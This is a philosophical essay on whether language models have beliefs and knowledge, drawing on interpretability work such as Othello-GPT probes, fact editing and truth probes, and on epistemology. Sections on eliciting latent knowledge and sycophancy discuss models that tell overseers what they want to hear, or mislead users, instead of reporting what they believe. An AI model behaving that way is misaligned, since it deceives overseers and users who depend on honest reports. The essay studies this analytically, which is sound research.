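
Most theories of belief require a believer to be disposed to act, and it isn't obvious that a language model can act. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this problem under interpretationism, Dennett's kind of theory, and answer that some models already control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up with a robotic arm when someone asks for it. They also think that producing text is acting. A person whose whole life consisted of sending and receiving messages could still have beliefs and desires, and many people's work is already like that.

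In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues had GPT-3 and GPT-4 play both roles. GPT-3 made more generous offers after it had played the second player. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but after it had made proposals, it was willing to accept a smaller share.

Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. A person who has received a low offer knows how it feels to refuse, and may offer more as a result. Another possible explanation is that earlier moves stay in the prompt, and almost anything in a prompt can influence what a model writes next. The evidence would be stronger if the models adjusted their offers sensibly to a variety of opponents. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence from games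 suggestive but not decisive.

Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They can break a large job into smaller ones, write and correct code in several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a list of steps and then follow it. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the fault, wants the tests to pass, and intends to rewrite the file.

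Such agents can now keep this up for a long time. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that got confused about manganese, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

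Sixteen hours' worth of programming requires keeping track of many facts about the program and using them when they matter. So these results are good evidence that agents meet something like Schwitzgebel's second and fourth conditions for many propositions about the code they are working on. We can't tell from the scores which propositions these are, because a score records only whether the finished work was right. An agent can also succeed by testing everything repeatedly instead of remembering what it found. A model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

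Goldstein and Levinstein list three reasons for caution about agents:

- *Their goals come from outside.* A user tells the agent what to do. But a nurse may want to hand out the pills only because it is her job, and this has no bearing on whether she knows where they are.
- *They don't last.* Each session starts from nothing, so an agent has no body of beliefs that grows over time. This is a fair point about standing knowledge, although the software around a model can save notes to a file, as it did in Smallville.
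- *Their dispositions may be shallow.* Training on human feedback, the company's instructions and the user's prompt all push the model in different directions, and it may have no settled way of deciding among them.

The last of these is closely related to the threat they consider most serious, that a model can behave very differently after a small change in the prompt. It is hard to see such a system as pursuing one goal by many means. One reply they think worth developing is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires.

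Another is that the model is stable underneath, because it always wants to please the user. On this view, a model that tells one person that waffles are better and another that eggs are better is lying to at least one of them rather than confused. The model could then still have beliefs, but we could no longer find out what they are by asking. If this view is right, the model's answers should change when users show what they want to hear, and stay the same when the new wording gives no hint. ChatGPT's mistake about the farmer's boat doesn't fit this well, since nobody would be pleased by an answer with seven crossings when one is enough.

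### Do models act on what they say?

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have knowledge in roughly the sense that books contain it, but argues that they never use it to decide what to do. In classical AI, a *knowledge-based* system acts on what it knows, so if it had known something different, it would have acted differently. Broersen thinks chatbots lack any mechanism that could produce this connection between knowledge and action.

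His main example is chess. A chatbot can recite all the rules, including some that many amateurs don't know. It can also play quite well, since its training text contained millions of games, yet it will suddenly make an illegal move. Similarly, it may tell you which opening works best against a certain famous player. If you then say that you are that player and start a game, it may not choose that opening.

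A chatbot agreed with Broersen that it should do what users ask, but when he asked it to stop replying, it replied. Chatbots also often apologize for a mistake and then make it again. In his view, this is because their makers trained them to apologize when users complain, not to avoid mistakes.

To show that the problem goes deeper than these slips, Broersen imagines training a model on chess books that describe the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. He concludes that what a model says and what it does are independent, and that they usually match because the people who wrote its training text acted on what they knew. He thinks more training will make the match closer but won't create a causal connection.

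The thought experiment shows that training to predict text *can* produce a model whose actions don't match its statements. It doesn't show that the two are unconnected in a model trained on ordinary books, where using earlier statements in the text is often a good way to predict what comes next. People's actions can also fail to match their statements. Some people learn at school that nobody should end a sentence with a preposition, and as adults they still recite the rule but regularly break it.

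There is also evidence of a connection. A model's own words go back into it as input. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research from 2022 in which models did much better on complex problems when they were prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right answer about manganese only after listing the elements with their numbers. When a coding agent writes a plan and then follows it, the plan seems to guide the work. Broersen would reply that the model only continues patterns in the text and never interprets it. But his test for a knowledge-based system was whether it would have acted differently if its knowledge had been different. We can apply that test by changing one line of the agent's plan and seeing whether the code changes to match.

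I therefore think Broersen goes too far in saying that what chatbots know is *never* the basis for what they do. But the gap he describes is real in many cases. Schmied and colleagues, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), report models that state the right choice and then make a different one. A model that does this with a fact fails the test of use for that fact, however well it answers questions about it. Hyman would say the model doesn't know the fact, because the fact isn't a reason the model can act on.

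### Looking and seeing

Cappelen and Dever think that most of this debate starts in the wrong place. We don't find out that other people have minds by applying a theory or examining their neurons. We talk to them. In the same way, we can simply observe that ChatGPT understands when we ask what the capital of France is, and that it answers correctly. They call this the Observation Premise. They then add a series of connections:

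- If something can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right, it has some knowledge of that subject.
- Anything that knows things also believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions and goals.
- Anything that chooses actions to reach its goals can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans, which is the "whole hog" of their title. They say they are not functionalists and that their argument doesn't depend on any theory of what the mind is. The connections only have to be reasonable inferences, like inferring that somebody who performs an action intended to do so.

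Cappelen and Dever reject the argument, made by some critics, that ChatGPT can't understand anything because it is just autocomplete. A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but it is also more than that. Millière and Buckner similarly point out that describing what engineers trained a system to do doesn't fully describe what the system does.

This is a good reply to a bad argument, but the Observation Premise has its own problem. Someone chatting with Block's machine would observe that it understands questions and answers them correctly, yet most of us would change our minds on learning how it works. So if we should start from observation, we must also be willing to let later discoveries overturn it. The step from answers to knowledge is open to question too. Radford's Albert gives correct answers and, in Radford's view, knows without believing. If Radford is right, the next step, from knowledge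 to belief, fails.

The argument also shows less than it seems to about whether a chatbot knows particular facts. Like most people, a chatbot could be a complete cognitive agent and still not know which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

### How much inconsistency do we allow people?

Cappelen and Dever reply to almost every reported failure of language models by saying that people fail in the same way. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up, and ignore questions to talk about something else. Adults have biases they can't get rid of, and for most of history they have been badly wrong about nature. We don't conclude that either group has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever argue that a standard for having beliefs is too high if a typical eight-year-old wouldn't meet it.

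A critic can argue that models fall below even this standard. Valmeekam and colleagues gave models hundreds of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks on a table. An early version of ChatGPT found a workable plan 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the model may have failed because it couldn't remember where the blocks were, rather than because it couldn't plan. They also report that the next version did noticeably better in their own informal trials. They think the next model could always undermine this kind of argument, and METR's figures support their view.

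They add that no single score can be used to compare models with people, because models do better than eight-year-olds at some tasks and worse at others. If failing at one task showed that a model can't plan, then doing worse than a model at one task would show that people can't plan either.

Another worry is that models make mistakes no sane person would make. When Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it answered that Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. They then asked whether anyone could cross on foot, and it explained why this was impossible. They suggest that it has a powerful urge to do what people ask, so it made up a record when the question had no correct answer.

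This may explain the answer, but if so, the model had the relevant fact and didn't use it. A teacher would say much the same about a pupil who knows that the Channel is deep but gets caught out by a trick question. She would be less forgiving if the pupil made such mistakes on ordinary questions. Cappelen and Dever make a related point about arithmetic. Someone who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975 has made a slip and can still add, but someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 probably can't.

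We excuse a person's mistake when we can see what got in the way and the person gets it right once the obstacle has gone, rather than allowing everyone a certain number of mistakes. Joe, for example, denies having beer because he is stingy, but he will fetch one once his guest has left. We can treat models in the same way. If ChatGPT ignores the size of the boat until someone tells it to read carefully, and after that uses it reliably in any puzzle about boats, we can reasonably blame something like inattention. If the right answer comes and goes with changes in wording that have nothing to do with boats, and nobody can predict which wordings will work, there is no obstacle to remove, so we have no grounds for excusing the mistakes.

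## Does it matter what happens inside the system?

Someone could run every test in the previous section without knowing how a language model works. For a dispositionalist who considers only outward behaviour, those tests are enough in principle, and the inner workings are at most evidence of how the model would respond in untried cases. A functionalist also needs some idea of what causes the model's good answers before she can be sure that they come from a belief. This is true whether she identifies the belief with a causal role or with the state that fills it.

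Suppose engineers find a separate mechanism behind each of a model's right answers about the pills. The dispositionalist and the functionalist will disagree about this model as they do about the care robot with three separate instructions. Now suppose the engineers find a single state that encodes the pills' location, but the model usually gives the wrong answer. The functionalist may say that the model has the belief but something interferes with its answers. The dispositionalist will ask what interferes, and whether the model would answer correctly without it. If nobody can tell her, she will say that the model lacks the belief, even though the engineers found that state.

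There is also a practical reason to look inside. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many theories of belief don't require inner representations. But it is hard to find out what a model believes by offering it bets, since it can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers who have a model's weights can read every number in it, change any of them, and start again from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models provided very little behaviour to study, which is less true now that coding agents work through long tasks.

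### A board inside a network

The best-known example of looking inside a system involves the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with four discs on the board, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and the model learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. In new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they trained another copy without any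 games that open at C5, which are about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

The next question was whether Othello-GPT, as they called the network, kept track of the board. It processes each move in eight layers, and each layer produces a list of 512 numbers, called *activations*. Unlike the weights, these change with every input. Li and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads information off the activations:

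1. They ran unfinished games through the network and recorded the activations after a particular layer.
2. An ordinary program worked out whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing.
3. They trained the probe to predict what was on each square from the activations alone.
4. They tested it on positions that they had left out of its training.

After the seventh layer, the probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. Always guessing "empty" would misclassify 47%. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% on a network with random weights, so training the network had made the board much easier to read.

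This probe was itself a small neural network. A simpler *linear* probe, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe to tell which discs belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than which were black, and accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. This makes sense, because the same rule determines the legal moves whichever colour is playing. Researchers can therefore miss a clear representation if they look for it using the wrong categories.

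Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Why a probe is not enough

The activations might contain information about the board that the network never uses. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her wrist, but the child doesn't learn her age that way. Or the network might not represent the board at all. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello in its own training to work out the board from the moves. The poor result with random weights is some evidence against this, since even a random network preserves some information about the moves.

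Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing its activations in the middle of a game. Suppose there is a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there and no change on the other squares. They had to do this in several layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the white disc. Then they let the network finish its calculation. If it uses the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6, even if some are illegal in the actual game.

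It did. Nanda and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 test cases and counted every move the network wrongly included or left out.

| Change to the activations | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.12 |
| Adding a fixed pattern of numbers for "mine" or "yours" | 0.10 |

According to Nanda and colleagues, the original edits worked even when no legal series of moves could have produced the altered board. The network can't have memorized what to do on such boards, so its representation of the board must help cause its predictions.

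This makes Othello-GPT look like the care robot with a single record of where the pills are, but its workings are less tidy. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board becomes correct. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has shortcuts for late positions, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Changing its representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Other researchers, cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, think it gets from the board to its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. That would be a reason to doubt that it understands Othello, but not that it represents the board, because the rules start from the board.

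### Five conditions on representation

Othello-GPT knows about one game at most. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether larger language models represent the world. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation.

A representation must *carry information* about what it represents. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if, in suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state make it more probable. A successful probe is good evidence of this weaker relation, and probes work on more than board games. Gurnee and Tegmark used them to read the locations of cities and landmarks, and the dates of events, from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text.

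Fodor held that a representation must also *have effects*. After the words "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the representation passes this test. More recent work has traced longer causal chains. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, wrote poetry, features for rhyming words became active before it wrote the line leading up to them. Some of its features also responded to the same concept in English, French and Chinese.

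Fodor also required that these effects *make sense as reasoning*. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about home-made objects and asked whether each was, for example, a mop. Like people's answers, its answers depended more on an object's structure and how someone used it than on why its maker had made it. This suggests that it uses a model of what causes what. But Musker and Pavlick had only its answers as evidence, and they were reluctant to draw that conclusion.

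There is also evidence that models do not fully meet this condition. Vafa and colleagues found that models can do well on existing tests even though their internal representations, for instance of a city's streets, are not fully coherent. Other researchers found that GPT-4o failed on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about Cheryl's birthday. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the model may have extremely complex, context-sensitive representations. That is possible, but a state that combines sensibly with other states in some contexts but not others only partly fills the role of a belief.

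According to structural theories, a representation must mirror the structure of what it represents, as a map mirrors the distances between towns. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired names for shades of red with the numbers that computers use to mix colours. GPT-3 could then work out the numbers for shades of blue, so it seems to have learned how colours relate, although it had never seen any. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that structure alone can't settle what a state represents, since different things can have the same structure. For example, a plan of one care home's corridors might fit another care home equally well.

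The last condition is *selection*. A toad has a state that becomes active when something small, dark and moving passes by. On one view, the state represents such things because toads that had it caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to evolution to meet this condition, since it keeps the weights that reduce errors. They don't think it matters that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

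A more serious worry is about what training selects for. Millière and Buckner note that learning to predict text doesn't seem to give a network's states the function of tracking the world, though it may give them the function of tracking grammar. They report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can give them the function of tracking the world. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that tracking the world may be a means of predicting text. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do so.

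A representation must be able to be wrong, so it matters what a state is for. If bees as well as flies activate a state in a frog, we could say that the state correctly represents flies-or-bees, and then it would never be mistaken. We need an account of the state's function to say that it is for detecting flies. Millière and Buckner suggest a way to test for error once we have such an account. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. We check whether a probe reads the subject as plural and, if so, change that state to singular. If the model now writes the correct verb, the mistake probably came from a false representation.

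Goldstein and Levinstein think that these conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent. They also distinguish representing the world from having beliefs about it, which also requires dispositions to act. They make a strong case that language models have states that carry information and affect what they write, but it is much less clear whether these states combine as beliefs do.

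### Looking for a mark of truth

A model might represent Paris, France and being a capital without representing it as *true* that Paris is the capital of France. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for something more specific, an inner mark that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from claims it treats as false. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

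- *Accuracy.* When researchers decode the mark, it is mostly right on subjects where they expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence.* The marks are consistent with one another, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with words such as "and" and "not".
- *Uniformity.* The same method of decoding works for cities, numbers, plants and so on.
- *Use.* The model relies on the mark in deciding what to write.

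A probe can easily be accurate by accident. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences didn't include negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

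Burns and colleagues tried to build a probe from consistency instead, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. But many other properties are consistent in much the same way, so a probe might detect, for example, what most people in the West believe. Herrmann and Levinstein report that this method was fragile too.

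There is some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern of activations that distinguishes true from false statements about cities can change when the statements are negative. To test use, they altered activations that seemed to mark a statement as true so that they marked it as false, then checked whether the model got worse at judging whether the statement was true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more practical test, in which a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If we reverse the model's mark for the claim that umbrellas keep people dry, it might recommend a newspaper instead.

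A test like this faces Chisholm's problem that a belief doesn't lead to any particular behaviour by itself. A model whose goal is to mislead its user also needs true beliefs about umbrellas, but will use them to give bad advice. We can't tell whether a model uses a mark in the right way without some idea of its goal.

Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it mainly by arguing that a uniform mark would let researchers identify a model's beliefs about subjects on which the researchers don't know the answers. They allow that a model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense. A functionalist can agree, because she needs one state that guides what the model does with the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and that state needn't resemble the model's states about plants.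 If a probe that works on one subject fails on another, the probe may just be too simple.

### Davies's tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding uses this idea of a single inner cause to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge. On Davies's account, tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An expert system has *explicit* knowledge of a fact if the fact is written in a database that it consults. A system merely *conforms* to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever produces them.

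Budding imagines a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It gives "Paris" for "The Eiffel Tower is located in", for "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and so on. It might have memorized each sentence separately. To have tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris, it must instead meet three conditions:

- Its inputs and outputs must have meanings.
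- A common inner cause must lead from all the sentences about the tower's location to the answer "Paris".
- Those sentences must share some property, as the network encodes them, that engages this cause.

An intervention can distinguish the two networks even if they always give the same answers. If one network's answers about where the tower is have a common cause, changing that cause will change all of them. In the network that has memorized everything, changing the cause of one answer won't affect the others. Functionalists drew the same distinction between the two care robots.

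Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't meet the third condition, because they encode the word "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so their encodings of these phrases share no exact property. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models encode words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and she thinks similarity is enough if it leads the model to process sentences containing those words in the same way. Experiments can test whether it does.

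### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Her main evidence comes from experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first looked for the place where a model stores a fact. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The important ones were in the middle layers, in parts of the network that seem to work like an index, taking in a name such as "Eiffel Tower" and returning information about the tower.

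They then changed the weights in one of these parts so that the model would associate the name with a different city. The edit affected the model's responses to paraphrases as well as to the sentence used to make the edit, and left most unrelated facts alone. When they changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model even wrote that someone walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. We would expect this if many of the model's answers depended on a common cause.

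The results were good, but some edits changed unrelated answers and others failed to change related ones. Paraphrases are also an easy test. If a woman came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin, she should also conclude that it is in Germany and that she can't visit it on a day trip to Versailles. Suppose an edit changes the model's answer about the city but not its answers about the country or the day trip. The model may lack a single state that plays the whole role of the belief, or it may store the fact in several places, only one of which the edit changed. A failed edit doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

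Successful edits are also hard to interpret. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be. An edit's success therefore doesn't show that the fact is stored at that location. Budding recognizes this problem and calls the evidence preliminary. It comes from an early model, GPT-J, and she thinks a common cause may extend over several layers.

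She also sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. One reason for doubt is that people can use a belief for almost any purpose, while tacit knowledge of, say, grammar may be useful only for speaking and understanding. Another is that none of Davies's conditions requires truth, so after a successful edit the model would have "tacit knowledge" that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. Like Newell's knowledge level, tacit knowledge is therefore closer to belief, or to a part of belief, than to knowledge.

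### Facts that a model doesn't state

A model might also encode a fact and never state it. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, is about this kind of hidden factual knowledge. Suppose a model always answers 1931 when asked which year a certain bridge opened, but a probe that reads the model's activations ranks the correct year, 1934, above all the other candidates. If the probe also works for bridges that weren't used to train it, the dates can't have come from the probe itself.

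If a probe detects the date in the model but the model doesn't give it when asked, a dispositionalist will want to try other questions before deciding whether the model knows it. If the model chooses 1934 from a list, or objects when someone says the bridge was open in 1932, it has some of the dispositions of a believer, like a man who recognizes his old phone number but can't recall it. If the date affects nothing that the model does or could easily do, the dispositionalist will deny that the model believes the bridge opened in 1934. A functionalist should also hesitate to call this a belief, since a state that only a probe can detect, and that has no effect on the model's other states, doesn't play the role of a belief. So the two theories disagree less in this case than we might expect.

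### Does competence require a model of the world?

We might learn something about the inside of a system from how well it performs. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that, roughly, the closer an agent comes to making the best choice under every possible change to its environment, the more accurate its model of cause and effect there must be. Friedl, Ward and colleagues use this theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues argue similarly that a generally competent agent must contain a model of its world.

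The 2024 theorem holds for almost all environments that meet certain conditions. The agent must make a single kind of decision in pursuit of one fixed goal. Different circumstances must call for different choices. And the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that affects how well the agent does. A route planner with too few users to influence the traffic might roughly meet these conditions. If it found the best route whichever roads flooded or closed, we could learn a lot about what causes delays by studying its choices.

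Making the best choice under *every* change is a demanding requirement, and today's chatbots make too many mistakes for the theorem to apply to them directly. The theorem also doesn't give functionalists what they are looking for. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by the policy it adopts in each set of circumstances, and a huge table like Block's could list the best policy for each set. The table would then contain a model of the world in the theorem's sense, although Block would say it had no thoughts.

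### Can training make a system report what it believes?

If a very capable system did have beliefs, we might want to ask it about things we couldn't check ourselves. Paul Christiano and others called this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable, though that answer may be false. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is still honest when he repeats the linesman's report.

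One of their examples is a system that judges whether pieces of computer code are correct. An engineer trains it by rewarding the answers she thinks are right, and she makes no mistakes during training. Later the system sees code with faults too subtle for her to notice. It may have learned to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. Either policy would have earned every reward in training, but only a system with the first, honest policy will tell her about the faults she missed.

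From this they prove that a training method can't guarantee an honest system if it depends only on what the system does and has no preference between systems that do equally well in training. This holds as long as the engineer would be wrong in some situation outside the training. If she also makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, the outcome is worse, because every sufficiently capable system will then say what she thinks.

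To simplify the problem, the proof assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question is about the value of one variable, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues show that honesty isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that it is unlikely, and the proof would not apply to a training method that favoured honest systems for some other reason.

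The theorem isn't an objection to dispositionalism, because the honest system and the one that imitates the engineer have different dispositions. They would give different answers about the subtle faults. But the engineer can't tell which answers are right, so she can't use them to find out which system she has.

Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use information about the system's internals when they train it. This may help, but probes can face the same ambiguity. People can train a probe for truth only on claims they have been able to check, and among those, the true claims tend to be the ones experts accept. A probe that detects what the engineer would accept could therefore pass all her tests and still miss the faults she can't see.

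## What more does a true belief need to count as knowledge in a machine?

Suppose a chatbot honestly and correctly reports that a bridge opened in 1934. Even if the chatbot believes this, on whichever theory of belief we prefer, it may be right only by luck, as Smith was in Gettier's examples. Epistemologists have proposed several further conditions for knowledge, and most of them can apply to a machine.

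### Reasons and reliable processes

The traditional condition is justification, or roughly, good grounds for the belief. Hannon, in *Knowledge, Concept of*, reports that most epistemologists don't require grounds that guarantee the belief is true, because people would then know almost nothing. They disagree about whether the believer must have access to the grounds. If access is required, an agent that found the bridge's date in the council's records and can cite them is better placed to know the date than a chatbot that produces it from its weights. If a user asks the chatbot for its grounds, it may write plausible ones that played no part in its answer.

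But people also forget their grounds for what they believe. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, quote the philosopher Alexander Bird, who remembers the melting point of lead but not the experience from which he learned it. He presumably still knows the melting point.

Alvin Goldman dropped the access requirement. In 1967 he proposed that a true belief is knowledge if the fact caused the belief in an appropriate way. He later realized that such a belief can still be true by luck, and proposed instead that knowledge must come from a *reliable process*, one that usually produces true beliefs. Hannon gives the example of someone who glances at a clock that stopped twelve hours ago and gets the right time. Her belief is true and she has ordinary grounds for it, but reading a stopped clock isn't a reliable way to tell the time.

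The reliability condition suits machines because an engineer can measure how often a machine is right without deciding whether it has access to its reasons. But it can't replace the requirement of belief. Robert Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but Brandom is reluctant to say it knows that it is seeing red, because he thinks it lacks the concept of red and so can't have that belief.

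It is also hard to say which process produced a given belief, which philosophers call the *generality problem*. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models. When the models attempted an answer, they were wrong on 34.0% of general questions and 57.4% of specialist ones. So a correct answer about medicine came from a rather unreliable process if we describe the process as "answering specialist questions", and from a more reliable one if we describe it as "answering questions". If we describe it as "answering this question in these words", it is almost always right or almost always wrong, because the experimenters set the models to pick the most probable token at every step, so a model nearly always repeats its answer. Goldman needs a way to choose among these descriptions, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

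### Tracking and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief must follow the truth from one situation to another. On his account, someone knows that p if and only if

- p is true,
- she believes that p,
- if p were false, she wouldn't believe it, and
- if p were true in slightly different circumstances, she would still believe it.

Nozick called this *tracking* the truth. If route planners have beliefs, the one with a working data feed tracks the closure of Mill Road, but the one with the frozen feed doesn't, because it would treat the road as closed even if it were open.

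It is less clear whether a language model tracks the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If Lyon had been the capital for the past century, the training text would have reflected this and the model would now answer "Lyon". If France had moved its capital to Lyon last week, a model without a search engine would still answer "Paris". Capitals rarely move, so we can perhaps ignore the second possibility. But train fares and the names of government ministers change often, so a model with fixed weights doesn't track them, even when its answer happens to be up to date.

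Tracking can also be too strict. In a case adapted from Ernest Sosa, a care robot drops a bag of laundry down a chute and records that the bag is in the basement. If the bag had got stuck, the robot would have recorded the same thing, so its belief doesn't track the truth. But if bags never get stuck in this chute, we would normally say that the robot knows where the bag is. Cases like this have led some philosophers to prefer a condition called *safety*, which a belief meets if it couldn't easily have been false. The robot's belief is safe because in nearly every situation close to the actual one, a bag that it drops reaches the basement.

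### The same question in ten wordings

Safety needs to be adjusted for truths that couldn't have been otherwise. A student who guesses that 91 is 7 × 13 has a belief that couldn't easily have been false, because it couldn't have been false at all. The usual remedy is to ask whether the same method could easily have led her to a false answer, and guessing could have.

For a language model, we can look for such errors by changing the wording. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". If a model gets only one right out of ten wordings that a user might equally well have typed, a user who happens to type that one gets a true answer by luck. If the model gets all ten right, its success didn't depend on which of them the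 user typed.

A model that fails on nine wordings arguably doesn't believe the answer either, since Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require it to give the answer consistently. So rewording the question tests for both belief and luck. But a model can pass this test and still be right by luck. Suppose the only page in the training text that dates the bridge is by a blogger who correctly guessed 1934. The model gives this date however we ask, but if the blogger had guessed 1931, it would give 1931 just as consistently. We would have to examine the training text to discover this kind of luck.

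Sadi and colleagues also found another kind of lucky correct answer. They asked every question twice, once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In 469 cases a model answered both versions. It was right only on the full version in 97 of them, as one would expect, and only on the incomplete version in 20. If a model gave the wrong tribe for Geronimo but the right one for an unnamed chief, its correct answer would hardly show that it knew which tribe Geronimo led.

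### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They count a model as believing p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives.

- *Coherent true belief.* p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies that p is false.
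- *Justified true belief.* p is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for the belief, such as training text that states p or a sound chain of reasoning.
- *Knowledge as basic.* The model has p in its "knowledge bank", a store of known propositions.
- *Intellectual virtue.* p is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief aims only at truth.
- *Correct prediction.* The model probably has a coherent true belief in p, and in the relevant propositions that follow from p.

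Fierro and colleagues illustrated some of these definitions with a small version of Meta's model Llama-3 and the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. They conclude that the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals in the sense of coherent true belief. It does know this in the sense of justified true belief, because it could explain correctly, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals. It also passes the test of correct prediction, because most mammals don't lay eggs.

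The first of these verdicts seems too harsh. When people say that mammals don't lay eggs, they aren't denying that there are exceptions, just as they aren't when they say that dogs have four legs. It would be fairer to ask the model whether *any* mammals lay eggs. The definition also requires logical omniscience. Because a tester can only sample the consequences, testing can show that a model fails the definition but never that it passes.

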